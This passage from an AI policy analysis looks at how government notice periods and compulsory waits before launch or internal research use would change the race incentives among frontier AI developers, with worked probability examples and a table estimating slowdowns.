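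Companies now have to estimate what officials will do as well as what rivals will do. A company might correctly guess that a rival's model is ready but misjudge the launch date by several weeks. An intervention against one developer also changes its competitive position. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days while its competitors could sell theirs. A limited release makes it harder to say when a model has launched, because partners can use and describe a model that ordinary customers can't buy.

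A notice period would make some rumours less dangerous. Suppose a company plans to launch in 60 days and, after hearing a rumour, estimates a 30% chance that its rival will launch within that time, with each day equally likely. If the company could launch in 14 days, as OpenAI did in 2022, rushing would have a 23% chance of putting it ahead of a rival that would otherwise have launched first. That is above the 20% threshold for rushing in the earlier worked example, so the company would rush. If it had to give 30 days' notice, the chance would fall to 15%, and it would keep to its plan.

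Advance notice would help more if it were public. A company that heard a rumour could check whether its rival had submitted a model, and if not, it would know that the rival could not launch for a month. In November 2022, a public list of submissions could have shown OpenAI's executives that Anthropic was not about to launch. They could not have used the list to launch before a rival, because a company that submitted its model after seeing a rival's submission would have to launch after that rival.

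The US framework doesn't work like this. The 30 days are a maximum, so some launches may come with much less notice. Participation is voluntary, so a company that has submitted nothing might still launch. And in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). However, officials and outside testers who know the submission dates could leak them, which would give some competitors better information about schedules than others and start more rumours.

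### Whether a common wait slows the race or starts it earlier

Suppose every developer had to wait the same number of days between submitting a model and launching it. The first to submit would be the first to launch, so the advantage of being first would be as large as before. Companies would have the same reason to rush, but they would rush to submit instead of to launch. They might cut their own testing short and submit a model with known faults, planning to fix it during the wait.

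Even so, a compulsory 30-day wait would guarantee outside testers at least that long, whatever the company had skipped beforehand. OpenAI fitted its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week because it had fixed the launch date but not the length of testing. Whether total testing time rose would depend on how much companies cut from the earlier stages.

The rules for models that fail the government's tests matter more than the length of the wait. Suppose submitting three weeks early raises a model's chance of failing by 40 percentage points. If a failure delays release by six weeks, the expected delay is 2.4 weeks, so submitting early saves time on average. If a failure delays release by eight weeks, the expected delay is 3.2 weeks, and the company does better to finish its own testing first. If the wait ends on schedule whatever the testers find, the company has no such reason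 to prepare.

A developer can still use a new model internally while it delays the launch. Amodei's November proposals address this. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable. He also wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

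OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, which gives a rough idea of how much such waits could slow progress. Suppose that a developer takes 75 days to build each model, that it can't begin the next one until it is allowed to use the last, and that each model improves on the last by the same amount.

| Wait before research use | Time for each model | Fall in the pace of progress |
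|---|---|---|
| None | 75 days | 0% |
| 14 days | 89 days | 16% |
| 60 days | 135 days | 44% |
| 90 days | 165 days | 55% |

The real effects would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because researchers can work with older models during the wait. A developer might also avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update, so someone would have to decide which models advance the frontier.

If the wait applied to everyone, a leader's head start would stay the same in days, but the leader could do less with it. With a 90-day wait in this example, a three-week lead would allow only as much progress as a lead of nine or ten days does now. In the race models, news of a close rival is most dangerous when a small lead can grow into a large one, and the wait would make that harder. It would therefore give companies less reason to rush, rather than just moving the date they rush towards earlier.

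Anthropic's voluntary wait can't have that effect on its own. It applies only to Anthropic, so a competitor that doesn't adopt it could gain up to two weeks with each new model. Losing two weeks is a small setback for a company several months ahead but a serious one for a company only three weeks ahead, so whether Anthropic can keep its promise without losing too much ground depends on how accurately it has estimated its rivals' progress.
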